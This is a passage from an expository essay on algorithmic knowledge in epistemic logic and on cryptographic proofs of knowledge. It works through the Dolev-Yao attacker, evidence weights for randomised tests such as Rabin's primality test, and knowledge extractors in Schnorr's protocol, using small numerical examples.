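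Putting the program into the state is also useful when agents reason about each other. When Eve intercepts Alice's encrypted message, Alice is unsure which algorithm Eve has. The awareness model doesn't represent Eve's algorithm, but in an algorithmic system Alice can consider points where Eve has different programs. If none of those programs recovers the message, Alice knows that Eve has no algorithmic knowledge of it.

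### Knowledge as derivation from fixed rules

An arbitrary program is difficult to reason about. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, therefore studies agents who work by applying a fixed set of rules, as Konolige's do. Each state contains a finite set O of *observations*, the facts that the agent can read off directly. He knows φ in the sense of K if φ is true in every state with the same observations. He has algorithmic knowledge of φ if he can derive φ from O by the rules:

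Xφ is true in a state with observations O exactly when O ⊢ φ

Here "⊢" stands for derivability by the agent's own rules, which may be much weaker than ordinary logic.

Pucella's main example is an attacker on a network. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave what is now the standard description of such an attacker in 1983. He can take messages apart and can decrypt them if he has the right key, but he cannot break the encryption. The rules for reading messages are:

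- from "I received x", derive "I have x";
- from "I have x and y joined together", derive "I have x" and "I have y";
- from "I have x encrypted under key k" and "I have the key that undoes k", derive "I have x".

Suppose the attacker has intercepted two messages. The first contains a secret encrypted under a key k₁, and the second contains the decryption key for k₁, encrypted under another key, k₂. He can't apply any decryption rule because he has neither decryption key. Then he intercepts the decryption key for k₂. He uses it on the second message to get the decryption key for k₁, which he uses on the first message to get the secret.

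Pucella counts the sentence "the attacker has the secret" as true as soon as the secret is part of any message the attacker has intercepted, even if that message is encrypted. So the attacker knows this sentence in the sense of K both before and after the last key arrives, but has algorithmic knowledge of it only after. In *Knowledge and Security*, a survey of the field, Pucella (2013) compares unencrypted messages to stones and encryption to putting things in locked boxes. An attacker who holds a box has the stone inside only if he can open the box.

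Each rule turns into an axiom for X. The decryption rule, for example, becomes the axiom that if the attacker has algorithmic knowledge that he has an encrypted message and that he has the key to decrypt it, then he has algorithmic knowledge that he has the decrypted message. Pucella proves that adding such axioms to a small basic set captures everything the agent can derive, but not everything he can't. The completeness theorem for a given set of rules covers only sentences in which X never stands under an odd number of negations. It therefore excludes "the attacker does not know the secret", the sentence a protocol designer most wants to prove. The designer has to establish it another way, for instance by searching all the derivations from what the attacker has seen.

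An agent who reasons by such rules also never loses algorithmic knowledge by observing more, because every derivation from the old observations is still available. This does not hold for all algorithms. For example, a program that handles long inputs poorly could answer "Yes" at first and "?" after another message.

Pucella also measures how hard it is to reason about such agents, that is, to decide whether a given formula of the logic is true in some state of some model. For one agent this problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a program can check quickly. The same problem is also NP-complete for propositional logic and for the logic of K with one agent. Adding X does not put the problem in a harder class because the modeller can choose the agent's rules. The modeller can treat each formula Xφ as an atomic sentence and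 pick its truth value, as long as the value is the same in all the states that the agent cannot tell apart, and then supply rules that produce those values.

If the rules are fixed in advance, the problem becomes at least as hard as deciding what the rules can derive, and for some sets of rules no program can decide that. For the attacker's rules, a program can decide it in polynomial time, because a derivation needs only parts of the available messages, the conclusion and the rules. The problem for the whole logic is then still NP-complete, provided that the number of observations in each state is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. With two or more agents and no restriction on their rules, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is again no harder than the logic of K.

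These results are about the logician's work, not how long an agent takes to find out what he knows. An agent who uses trial division has the same task whether a logician finds the theory of such agents easy or hard.

Another way to model the attacker is to keep K and change which states count as indistinguishable. Pucella's survey describes a version where a blank token replaces every encrypted message that the attacker cannot open, so that two states with different secrets look the same to him. If the model contains enough alternative messages, K then agrees with the attacker's rules about which messages he has. If there is only one state in which he has received an encrypted message, he knows its content trivially. This version works because the model assumes that an encrypted message reveals nothing. We cannot replace the product of two primes with a blank, because the receiver of 8051,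 for example, can see at once that it is odd and not divisible by 5. If we leave the number as it is, he knows the factors according to K.

### Few laws, and mere belief

Halpern and colleagues concede that X has no interesting properties of its own if the algorithms are unconstrained, as the expressiveness theorem implied. They also concede that without soundness X is a notion of belief, since an algorithm may answer "Yes" to anything. Pucella agrees on the second point, and keeps the word "knowledge" only for consistency with earlier work.

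Some laws hold even with no constraints, but they connect X with K. If an agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, he knows in the sense of K that he has it, and if he lacks it, he knows that he lacks it. Both laws hold because his local state includes his algorithm and data, which together determine the algorithm's answer.

The lack of laws seems to me less serious than it sounds, because a law that held for every algorithm would have to hold even for bad ones. Some laws do hold once we constrain the algorithm. For example, if the algorithm is sound, whatever the agent knows is true, and if it has a rule for joining two sentences with "and", the agent knows a conjunction whenever he knows both parts. But we can't predict anything about an agent from the logic alone, without studying his algorithm.

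The belief objection is more serious, because the reply to it depends on K. An algorithm is sound if its answers agree with K, so we need K to determine when a "Yes" amounts to knowledge. Algorithmic knowledge with a sound algorithm is therefore the part of possible-worlds knowledge that the agent's program can establish. This notion still distinguishes the trial divider from someone who merely holds the number.

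It is also unclear how widely we should require an algorithm to be sound. The original definition covers every sentence and every point where the agent uses the algorithm, so a program that is right about a million numbers and wrong about one counts as unsound. Randomised tests, which err with a small probability, have the same difficulty. Halpern and colleagues mention that one can restrict soundness to chosen sentences and data, as they do with completeness. But if we restrict it to one sentence and one number, constant algorithms can qualify again. For example, a program that always answers "Yes" is both sound and complete on the question whether 8051 has a prime factor below 90. For the receiver, a reasonable middle choice is to require soundness for all the numbers that the sender could have picked. If nobody has listed an agent's possible inputs, the modeller has to choose the range,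 and whether the agent knows something can depend on that choice.

Another difficulty arises when we say that an agent does *not* know something. Xφ is false if the agent's program fails to answer "Yes", which may only show that the program is a poor one. Suppose an attacker who relies on trial division intercepts a 2,048-bit product of two primes that differ by 2. He has no chance of finding the primes, so he has no algorithmic knowledge of them. But the product is one less than a perfect square, as 10403 is one less than 102², so anyone who adds 1 and takes the square root gets the number halfway between the primes. The product is therefore unsafe to use, even though this attacker cannot factor it.

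A cryptographer needs to rule out every feasible program, not just the one in the attacker's state. But requiring that no fast program output the factors is too strong, because for any given product there is one that simply prints them. Storing a program in the agent's state does not solve this constant-algorithm problem here, because the claim covers programs that the attacker may not have.

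## Randomised knowledge algorithms and the evidence in their answers

Cryptographers have to rule out attackers that may toss coins, and many of the fastest programs that honest agents use toss coins too. The definition of algorithmic knowledge given so far doesn't cover such programs. It makes Xφ true when the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to φ, but an algorithm that tosses coins can answer "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next with the same data. Many are also unsound, because they sometimes give a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the definition to cover randomised algorithms.

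### Putting the coin tosses into the state

We could give Xφ a probability instead of a truth value. Halpern and Pucella reject this because it is unclear what probability a compound sentence should then have. If we multiply the probabilities of the parts, the conjunction of a sentence with probability 1/2 and its negation has probability 1/4, even though it is a contradiction.

They keep truth values and make the algorithm deterministic by giving it the results of the tosses as an extra input. A *derandomiser* v contains one sequence of heads and tails for each agent. Sentences are now true or false at a pair (s, v), where s is an ordinary state:

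Xᵢφ is true at (s, v) exactly when i's algorithm, run on φ in state s with the tosses vᵢ, answers "Yes"

The model also includes a probability distribution over derandomisers. The probability that the algorithm answers "Yes" in state s is the total probability of the derandomisers that lead to a "Yes" there. For an algorithm that ignores its coins, the definition gives the same results as before.

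The agent's local state does not contain v, so he knows φ in the sense of K only if φ is true at every state he cannot distinguish from s, whatever the tosses. He can therefore have algorithmic knowledge of φ without knowing, in the sense of K, that he has it, because other tosses might have led to another answer. This cannot happen with a deterministic algorithm, and that was one of the few laws that held for all of them. Halpern and Pucella suggest reading Xφ as a claim about what the algorithm would answer if the agent ran it with the tosses in v.

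Randomising an algorithm does not by itself make it unsound. Suppose that the Dolev-Yao attacker, who can only open messages with the right key, also guesses r keys at random and tries them. He answers "Yes" only when he has extracted the message, so his "Yes" is always right. Guessing also helps him little. Halpern and Pucella show that if the intercepted messages use k different keys out of N possible ones, and k is less than half of N, the probability that guessing helps is below 1 − e^(−2rk/N). For a million guesses at a single 128-bit key, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻³³.

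Soundness fails in their next example. Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. He can't examine it, but he can have it tossed. To test whether the coin is double-headed, his algorithm tosses it once and answers "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails. If the coin is fair, the algorithm answers "Yes" half the time. Even a true "Yes" violates soundness, because a sound algorithm may answer "Yes" only if Bob knows in the sense of K that the coin is double-headed, and he never knows this because his local state is the same for both coins. Bob could toss the coin more often and answer "Yes" only if every toss lands heads. That would make mistakes rarer, but the algorithm would still be unsound because a fair coin can land heads every time.

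### The weight of a "Yes"

Ten heads in a row are better evidence for a double-headed coin than one head is, but this is hard to express in a logic that assigns probabilities to the tosses and not to the choice of coin. Halpern and Pucella's *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* gives the example of Bob, who wants to know the probability that the next toss lands heads. It is 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed, so even after a hundred heads he can conclude only that it is one or the other.

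To measure the evidence, they use a formula that Glenn Shafer proposed in 1982. Take a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and let μ_h(ob) be the probability of the observation ob if hypothesis h is true. The *weight of evidence* that ob lends to h is

w(ob, h) = μ_h(ob) / (the sum of μ_h′(ob) over all the hypotheses h′)

In Bob's case the observations are his algorithm's answers. With one toss, the probability of "Yes" is 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair. A "Yes" therefore gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and the fair hypothesis a weight of 1/3. A "No" gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of 0 and the fair hypothesis a weight of 1, since a double-headed coin cannot land tails. With ten tosses, the probability of "Yes" for a fair coin falls to 1/1024, so the weight a "Yes" gives the double-headed hypothesis rises to 1/(1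 + 1/1024), or about 0.999.

Neither 2/3 nor 0.999 is the probability that the coin is double-headed. That also depends on how likely the coin was to be double-headed before anyone tossed it, which is its *prior* probability. Suppose somebody drew the coin at random from a barrel that holds a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin. By Bayes' rule, a weight w and a prior α give the *posterior* probability, the one that takes the observation into account:

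wα / (wα + (1 − w)(1 − α))

| Heads in a row | Weight for "double-headed" | Probability for a coin from the barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.000000002 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.999999999 | 0.52 |

After ten heads, the weight for the double-headed coin is 0.999, but the coin is still almost certainly fair. The odds that it is double-headed start at one to a billion and double with each head, so it takes about thirty heads to make them even. If the two kinds of coin were equally likely at the start, the posterior would equal the weight, which may be why people are tempted to read a weight as a probability.

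Halpern and Pucella therefore treat evidence as a function that takes a prior and returns a posterior. Bob can work out the function without knowing the prior, because it depends only on how often his algorithm answers "Yes" for each kind of coin.

### Reliable algorithms

An algorithm is *(α, β)-reliable* for φ in a model if it meets two conditions at every state:

- if φ is true, the algorithm answers "Yes" with probability at least α;
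- if φ is false, it answers "Yes" with probability at most β.

Bob's algorithm with one toss is (1, 1/2)-reliable for "the coin is double-headed", and with ten tosses it is (1, 1/1024)-reliable. (Cryptographers tolerate an error of a similar kind, the knowledge error, when a machine convinces a verifier without knowing a secret.)

Halpern and Pucella prove a theorem that turns reliability into evidence. Suppose that the algorithm always answers "Yes" or "No", that α and β are not both 0, and that the agent does not already know, in the sense of K, that φ is false. Then a "Yes" lends φ a weight of at least

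α / (α + β)

In the proof, x is the probability of "Yes" at a state where φ is true, and y is its probability at a state where φ is false. The weight of a "Yes" for φ is x/(x + y), which grows with x and shrinks as y grows, so it is smallest when x = α and y = β. By the same reasoning, the weight of a "No" for φ is at most (1 − α)/(2 − α − β), unless α and β are both 1 or the agent already knows φ.

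Complexity theorists classify randomised algorithms by such numbers. An algorithm in the class BPP is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable, so a "Yes" has a weight of at least 3/4. An algorithm in the class RP is (1/2, 0)-reliable, so it never answers "Yes" when φ is false, but it may answer "No" with probability up to 1/2 when φ is true. Its "Yes" therefore has weight 1 and establishes φ, while a "No" leaves φ with a weight of up to 1/3.

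Weighing the evidence in an answer helps with a problem similar to the constant-algorithm problem. A program that always answers "Yes" is (1, 1)-reliable for every sentence, and its "Yes" has a weight of only 1/2 when φ is true at some states the agent considers possible and false at others. The agent still has algorithmic knowledge of φ under the definition, but a weight of 1/2 means the answer gives him no reason to believe φ.

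The theorem does not fix how much weight of evidence an agent needs before a "Yes" amounts to knowledge. Halpern and Pucella ask when the agent should act on a "Yes". If he has a prior, he can calculate the posterior and act if it is high enough. If he has none, he can work out which priors would make the posterior high enough and consider whether he is willing to assume one of them. For example, after a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm, a prior of 0.01 is enough for a posterior above 0.9.

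### Testing whether a number is prime

The coin could have been of either kind, but whether a number n is prime is fixed. If Alice has n in her local state, she therefore knows, in the sense of K, whether it is prime, and any probability distribution over the worlds she considers possible gives "n is prime" a probability of 0 or 1. In practice she has to run a test, and for large numbers she would probably use Michael Rabin's randomised test.

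To test an odd number n, Alice writes n − 1 as 2^v × u with u odd, and picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2. She computes the remainders of a^u, a^(2u), a^(4u) and so on, up to the exponent (n − 1)/2, after division by n. The test returns "prime" if the first remainder is 1 or any of them is n − 1, and "composite" otherwise. According to the University of Waterloo course notes *Randomized Computation*, the running time grows as the cube of the number of bits in n, so the test runs in polynomial time.

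Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988) give the test's error rates in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*. A prime always gets the answer "prime", so the answer "composite" is always right. An odd composite number gets the answer "prime" with probability below 1/4. The test is therefore (1, 1/4)-reliable for "n is prime", and if Alice does not yet know the answer, "prime" has a weight of at least 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. If she runs ten rounds and all of them answer "prime", the weight is at least 1/(1 + 4⁻¹⁰), or about 0.999999.

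These weights are lower bounds because the error rate depends on the number being tested. The test never errs on 8051, because the only values of a that would produce the answer "prime" are 1 and 8050, which Alice does not pick. On 79,003, which is 199 × 397, it errs in 24.8 per cent of rounds. When the error rate varies like this, Halpern and Pucella calculate a weight for every combination of states that the agent considers possible, and report the lowest and the highest.

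But if n is in Alice's local state, only one number is possible. The weight for "n is prime" is 1 if n is prime and 0 if it is not, whatever the test answers, so the theorem gives her no information. To avoid this, Halpern and Pucella return to Hintikka's impossible worlds. Alice considers one world in which n is prime and, for each k above n/2, a world in which n is composite and exactly k choices of a reveal this. Only one of these worlds is mathematically possible, but she can't tell which. The answer "prime" then gives "n is prime" a weight of at least 2/3. (They use a weaker error bound of 1/2 where Beauchemin and colleagues have 1/4.) This is the intended result, but algorithmic knowledge must be combined with another repair of K to describe Alice's uncertainty.

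People who use the test often report that a number is "prime with probability 1 − 4⁻ᵏ" after k rounds. Beauchemin and colleagues object that this makes no sense, because any given integer is either prime or not. They also reject the claim that someone who relies on the test will be wrong at most once in 4ᵏ times, since that depends on which numbers he tests. If all of them are composite, he is wrong every time he announces a prime. Without a prior, he can say only that if the number is composite, he has seen an event whose probability was at most 4⁻ᵏ. This bound, like the weight, depends on how the test behaves on composite numbers.

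A prior is available when someone picks the number at random, as in generating RSA primes. About 1 in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime. If one round answers "prime", the bound of 1/4 guarantees only that the odds of the number being prime have risen by a factor of at least four, so the probability that it is composite could still be almost 99 per cent. After ten rounds, that probability is at most about 1 in 3,000, a much weaker guarantee than 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

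In practice, the test errs on most composite numbers far less than a quarter of the time. Beauchemin and colleagues prove that for large enough random numbers, the probability of ending up with a composite is below 4⁻ᵏ. They also prove that any composite on which a round has a non-negligible chance of failing can be factored quickly, so the test almost never fails on composites that are hard to factor.

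### What reliability is relative to

Reliability is defined for a particular sentence, set of states and algorithm, and changing any one of them can change the numbers.

Halpern and Pucella give the example of a robot that measures its distance to a wall. If the true distance is m, the sensor reads m with probability 1/2, and m − 1 or m + 1 with probability 1/4 each. To decide whether the wall is at most 10 units away, the robot takes one reading and answers "Yes" if it is 10 or less. The robot always answers "Yes" at a distance of 9 or less and never does at 12 or more. It answers "Yes" with probability 3/4 at 10 and 1/4 at 11. The algorithm is therefore (3/4, 1/4)-reliable, and a "Yes" has a weight of at least 3/4.

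Now suppose we ask the robot whether the distance is an even number, and it answers "Yes" if the reading is even. If the distance is even, the reading is even with probability 1/2. If the distance is odd, the probability is also 1/2, because the reading is even whenever the sensor is off by one. A "Yes" therefore has a weight of 1/2, and the sensor is useless for this question even though it was good enough for the first.

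An algorithm's reliability for φ does not by itself determine its reliability for "not φ", because its answers to the two need not be related. If it answers "not φ" by reversing its answer to φ, then (α, β)-reliability for φ becomes (1 − β, 1 − α)-reliability for "not φ". For example, Rabin's test is then (3/4, 0)-reliable for "n is composite".

An algorithm's reliability depends on the set of states considered. If the wall were never 10 or 11 units away, the robot's answer to the first question would always be right, and the algorithm would be (1, 0)-reliable. One round of Rabin's test always correctly answers "composite" on some products of two primes, such as 8051, but on 79,003 its probability of error is close to the maximum.

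This choice also brings back the problem with constant algorithms, as restricting soundness to a single number did. If a sentence is true at every state in the model, a program that always answers "Yes" is (1, 0)-reliable for it. Reliability therefore measures something about the agent only if the set of states contains cases on which a bad algorithm would fail. The same is true of the error rate of a probe (a small model trained to read an answer from a neural network's activations), because researchers measure it for one question on one collection of inputs.

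## Knowledge extractors in cryptography

Measuring an algorithm's reliability requires knowing how it behaves on many cases. A party to a cryptographic protocol can't learn this about the other party's machine, which may be running any program. The party sees only the messages the machine sends. If the machine's owner claims that the machine knows a secret, the party has to judge the claim from those messages alone.

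Tompa, in *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, imagines an associate who hands you a 500-digit number and says that he knows its prime factors. If he told you the factors, you could check them, but he wants to keep them secret. A test showing that the number is composite doesn't verify his claim, because the claim is about what he knows.

### Knowledge about knowledge

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. In such a proof, a *prover* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987), Feige, Fiat and Shamir wanted to hide even whether the statement is true. Their prover shows only that he knows whether it is true, so the verifier learns about the prover's state of knowledge but nothing about the statement itself.

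Feige and colleagues illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which was still open in 1987, although they call the example technically inaccurate. A mathematician could convince a sceptic that he had settled the problem without revealing whether he had found a proof or a counterexample. An accurate example is the question of whether the smaller prime factor of a 2,048-bit product of two primes ends in 3. The two factors are a short proof of the answer, whether it is yes or no. They prove that in all such cases a prover can show that he knows the answer without revealing it.

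Their practical aim was identification. Someone who identifies himself with a password gives the other side the means to impersonate him. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, describe a safer login. Alice picks two large primes and a secret number Y, then registers N, the product of the primes, and X, the remainder when Y² is divided by N. Whenever she logs in, she proves that she knows a square root of X modulo N. Proving only that a square root exists would be pointless, because everyone knows that Alice constructed X as a square.

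The computer should therefore accept X from Alice and reject the same X from Bob. Feige and colleagues note that the right decision depends on the prover's state of knowledge, not on any property of the number. They mention Halpern and Moses's work on knowledge in distributed systems and expect that combining the two approaches would be useful in logic and distributed computing.

### Questions that give the factors away

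Suppose that a prover claims to know the prime factors of 8051. Extracting square roots modulo a product of two primes is as hard as factoring it, so he might demonstrate his knowledge by extracting some. Feige and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. If the prover chooses the numbers himself, the verifier has no reason to be convinced, because the prover could square 90 and present the remainder modulo 8051, which is 49, as a number he had drawn at random.

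If the verifier draws the numbers, about a quarter of them have square roots modulo 8051, and the prover returns one root for each of these. An honest verifier can't find the factors from the answers. But a slightly different verifier could pick 7 and send its square, 49. This has four square roots modulo 8051, namely 7, 90 and their negatives, 8044 and 7961. The prover can't tell which one the verifier started from, so half the time he returns 90 or 7961. If he returns 90, the verifier has the factors, since

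90² − 7² = 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Anyone who can answer the honest verifier's questions would therefore reveal the factors if asked the right questions. So we can say, without looking at his program, that he knows the factors. The modified verifier acts as an *extractor*.

A dishonest verifier can ask the same questions, so the secret is safe only if the extractor can do something the verifier can't. Usually, the extractor can *rewind* the prover, returning him to an earlier point in the conversation and asking him something else.

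### Schnorr's protocol

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol, in which the secret is an exponent, or *discrete logarithm*, is the standard example of rewinding. Tompa and Woll's *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information* (1987) had already given a proof of knowledge for such secrets.

We can work through it using remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat, so we can add and multiply exponents modulo 11. The prover's secret is 7 and the public value is 2⁷, which is 13. In this small example anyone can find the secret by trying all the exponents. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where nobody knows a feasible way to find the secret on an ordinary computer.

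1. The prover picks a random exponent, say 4, and sends the *commitment* 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random *challenge* from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends the *response* 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ modulo 23. Both are 8, so he accepts.

The random 4 hides the secret, because for any given challenge it makes every response from 0 to 10 equally likely.

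An extractor lets the prover reach the end of this conversation and then returns him to the moment just after he sent 16. Now it sends the challenge 8. The prover answers 4 + 8 × 7 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11. If r is the random exponent and w the secret, the two responses give

3 = r + 3w and 5 = r + 8w (modulo 11)

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates r:

w = (3 − 5)/(3 − 8) = 2/5 = 2 × 9 = 7 (modulo 11)

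Dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 9 here, because 5 × 9 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11.

The verifier can't do this because he gets only one response for each commitment, and the prover picks a new random exponent for each conversation. A prover who used the exponent 4 twice would reveal his secret to anyone who saw both conversations.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can still pass the check by luck. He guesses that the challenge will be 3 and decides to respond with 1. Then he computes the commitment that would make the check succeed, 2¹/13³ = 4. If the challenge is 3, the verifier accepts. For any other challenge he has no response ready, so he succeeds one time in eleven. A definition of proving knowledge has to allow for this chance of success.

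### The definition

Bellare and Goldreich define a proof of knowledge in these terms:

- R is a witness relation, and x is a statement for which a witness exists. In the example, x is the public value 13 (with 23 and 2), and the witness is 7.
- A *prover function* P gives a probability distribution over the prover's next message for every statement and every conversation so far. It may be any function at all, even one that nobody could compute.
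- p(x) is the probability that P convinces the verifier V on x.
- κ(x) is the *knowledge error*, a number between 0 and 1.
- K is the extractor, an algorithm that may toss coins. K receives x and may query P by supplying the beginning of any conversation and receiving a next message. Each query counts as one step.

V, which must run in polynomial time, is a *knowledge verifier* for R with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions:

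1. *Non-triviality*: some prover always convinces V on every x that has a witness.
2. *Validity*: there are a constant c and an extractor K such that, for every prover function P and every x that has a witness, if p(x) > κ(x), then K outputs a witness for x within an expected number of steps of at most

|x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x))

Here |x| is the length of the statement. The less often a prover convinces the verifier, the more time the extractor has. If p(x) is at most κ(x), the definition implies nothing about the prover.

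For the small version of Schnorr's protocol, κ is 1/11. Suppose a prover always sends the commitment 16 and can answer j of the 11 challenges, so p = j/11. The extractor tries random challenges until it gets a valid response, which takes 11/j attempts on average. Then it tries the other challenges at random until it gets another valid response, which takes 10/(j − 1) attempts on average. The expected total is less than 2/(p − κ).

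| Challenges the prover can answer | Probability of convincing | Average attempts | 1/(p − κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 15.5 | 11 |

A prover who can answer only one challenge does no better than one who guesses the challenge, and the definition does not determine whether he knows the secret.

The calculation is harder if the prover varies his commitment, because the extractor must then find one for which he can answer at least two challenges. Randomised provers also cause a subtler problem. Bellare and Goldreich show in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge* that defining proofs of knowledge for deterministic provers does not automatically cover randomised ones, although they close this gap for all natural cases.

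Bellare and Goldreich prove that repeating a protocol m times in sequence reduces its knowledge error from κ to essentially κᵐ. Six repetitions of the small example would reduce the error from 1/11 to about 1 in 1.8 million. Real protocols usually draw the challenge from a much larger range instead.

A verifier who has accepted one conversation can't be certain that the prover knows the secret, because the extractor's running time depends on how often the prover would succeed, and the verifier has seen him succeed only once. Feige and colleagues call this kind of evidence circumstantial. The verifier is in the same position as someone who relies on Rabin's primality test. Either the prover would succeed often enough for an extractor to get the secret, or the verifier has seen an unlikely event.

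The 1992 definition is still in use. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) states it almost unchanged for a protocol about unsatisfiable logical formulas, which are false under every assignment of truth values. The witness is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, which its owner may want to hide because it could reveal how a commercial program searches for such proofs.

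### What the earlier definitions left out

The definition of Feige and colleagues also uses an extractor, but only for provers with a reasonable chance of success. For each power a of the input length n, there is an extractor that almost always finds the witness if the prover convinces the verifier with probability above 1/nᵃ. Tompa and Woll instead bound the probability that the verifier accepts and yet the extractor fails. This must be at most some fixed error ε below 1. A prover who convinces the verifier with probability ε/2 can't exceed that bound, so the condition says nothing about him. (Repeating the protocol makes ε smaller.)

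Bellare and Goldreich point out that a probability can fail to be reasonable in this sense without being negligible. The usual practice of ignoring negligible probabilities therefore does not justify ignoring every prover who rarely succeeds. Suppose a prover convinces the verifier with probability 1/nᵏ, where k changes with the statement and takes every value 1, 2, 3 and so on infinitely often. For n = 100, the probability is one in a hundred when k = 1 and one in ten billion when k = 5. The probability is not negligible, because it equals 1/n infinitely often. But for any fixed a, it also falls below 1/nᵃ infinitely often, so none of the extractors of Feige and colleagues covers all the statements.

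It matters that an extractor works for every success probability p when a proof of knowledge is one step in a larger protocol. Suppose Alice will send Bob the witness for x, if there is only one, provided that he convinces her he already has it. This should give him nothing new. To prove that, Bellare and Goldreich use a simulator that reconstructs what Bob sees without Alice's help. Bob convinces Alice with probability p, and otherwise receives nothing. When he succeeds, the simulator has to produce the witness by running the extractor, which takes time proportional to 1/p if the knowledge error is zero. The expected time is p × 1/p times a polynomial, so p cancels out, however small it is. The proof fails if the extractor doesn't work for every p. Some encryption schemes had relied on this kind of argument for a service that decrypts a message only for people who already know what it says.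 Bellare and Goldreich considered those schemes secure, but held that nobody had proved it.

Bellare and Goldreich show that one can treat a knowledge error below 1/(2t) as zero, where t is the time needed to find a witness from x alone. Someone can always guess the challenge, but if the chance of guessing is small enough, the extractor's time limit, which grows with 1/p, is long enough to find the witness by brute force.

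The knowledge error also lets us describe a single round of a protocol. In one protocol for proving knowledge of an isomorphism between two graphs (a relabelling that turns one into the other), the verifier has only two challenges to choose from, and a cheating prover passes half the time. Earlier definitions could describe only a long series of such rounds, but under the newer definition one round is a proof of knowledge with error 1/2.

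Bellare and Goldreich make three other changes. They drop the polynomial-time limit on provers, which Feige and colleagues had imposed on the grounds that an infinitely powerful prover knows everything about its inputs. Their extractor doesn't receive the prover's private input, unlike the extractors in both earlier definitions. Their definition also requires nothing for statements that have no witness. This last change doesn't affect Alice's login, because X has a square root by construction.

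The extractor's time limit applies to its average running time, so it may occasionally run for very long. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich later gave a more restrictive version for machines with a strict polynomial limit.

### What the extractor may do to the machine

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested informally that a machine knows a secret if some polynomial-time machine with complete control over it can print the secret. Feige and colleagues considered this definition very broad. The secret might be in a part of the machine's code that the machine never reads, or emerge only from a complicated calculation on the results of many runs. A machine could then know a secret in such a bizarre way that the verifier had no chance of detecting this knowledge.

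They therefore required a single extractor that works for every prover who convinces the verifier. Analysing a prover's program is of little use to such an extractor, since different provers run different programs. It only needs to reset the prover and run it again with the same random choices, as the extractor in Schnorr's protocol does to get two responses for the same commitment 16.

In Bellare and Goldreich's definition, the extractor queries the prover as an *oracle*, seeing its answers but not how it finds them. Rewinding then means asking for the prover's next message after "16, 3" and then after "16, 8". Since each query counts as one step, the definition also applies to provers that take exponentially long to answer.

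Other versions let the extractor read the prover's code. In *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, Pass (2006) has the extractor take a description of the prover as input. This allows more machines to count as knowing a secret, although extraction can still fail for provers with auxiliary input or obfuscated code. Bellare and Goldreich object to giving the extractor the prover's private input, because they want to define the knowledge that the *interaction* demonstrates, which may be less than what the prover knows. For example, a machine that stores the number 7 and never sends a message demonstrates no knowledge.

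Requiring a single extractor also rules out constant algorithms, which caused trouble for algorithmic knowledge. A program that always prints 7 gives the right answer for the public value 13, but the extractor K has to work for every public value.

### Could compute and has computed

K is a separate procedure, so it's not obvious why something it finds out should count as the *machine's* knowledge. Cryptographers usually answer, as Pass does, that a prover that convinces the verifier can run the extractor on its own code and so reconstruct the witness in probabilistic polynomial time. In the example, the prover could play the verifier's part against a copy of itself, send the copy the challenges 3 and 8 after the same commitment, and calculate (3 − 5)/(3 − 8).

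This argument assumes that the prover has its own program and can rewind it. Suppose Bob has no secret and forwards messages between Alice and the computer while she is logging in. The computer accepts, but Bob can't rewind Alice, so he can't extract the secret by himself. The definition still holds, because the prover function describes whatever produces the messages, here Bob and Alice together. We can therefore conclude only that the two of them jointly know the secret.

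The argument also assumes that the prover has the resources to run the extractor on itself. The extractor may need few queries, but the prover must compute every answer. If each answer takes exponential time, so does self-extraction. Bellare and Goldreich accept this, and consider it an advantage that their definition applies to the knowledge of such provers.

Even when self-extraction is cheap, it shows only that the prover *could* compute the secret. Consider a machine that always sends the commitment 16 and looks up its responses in this table:

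| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The machine convinces the verifier every time, and an extractor can compute the secret, 7, from any two columns of its table. But the machine has never calculated the secret, and nothing in it labels 7 as the secret exponent. (The 7 in the table is the response to challenge 2.) It has no answer when asked whether the secret is odd, so it lacks algorithmic knowledge of that fact, although it knows the secret under the extractor-based definition.

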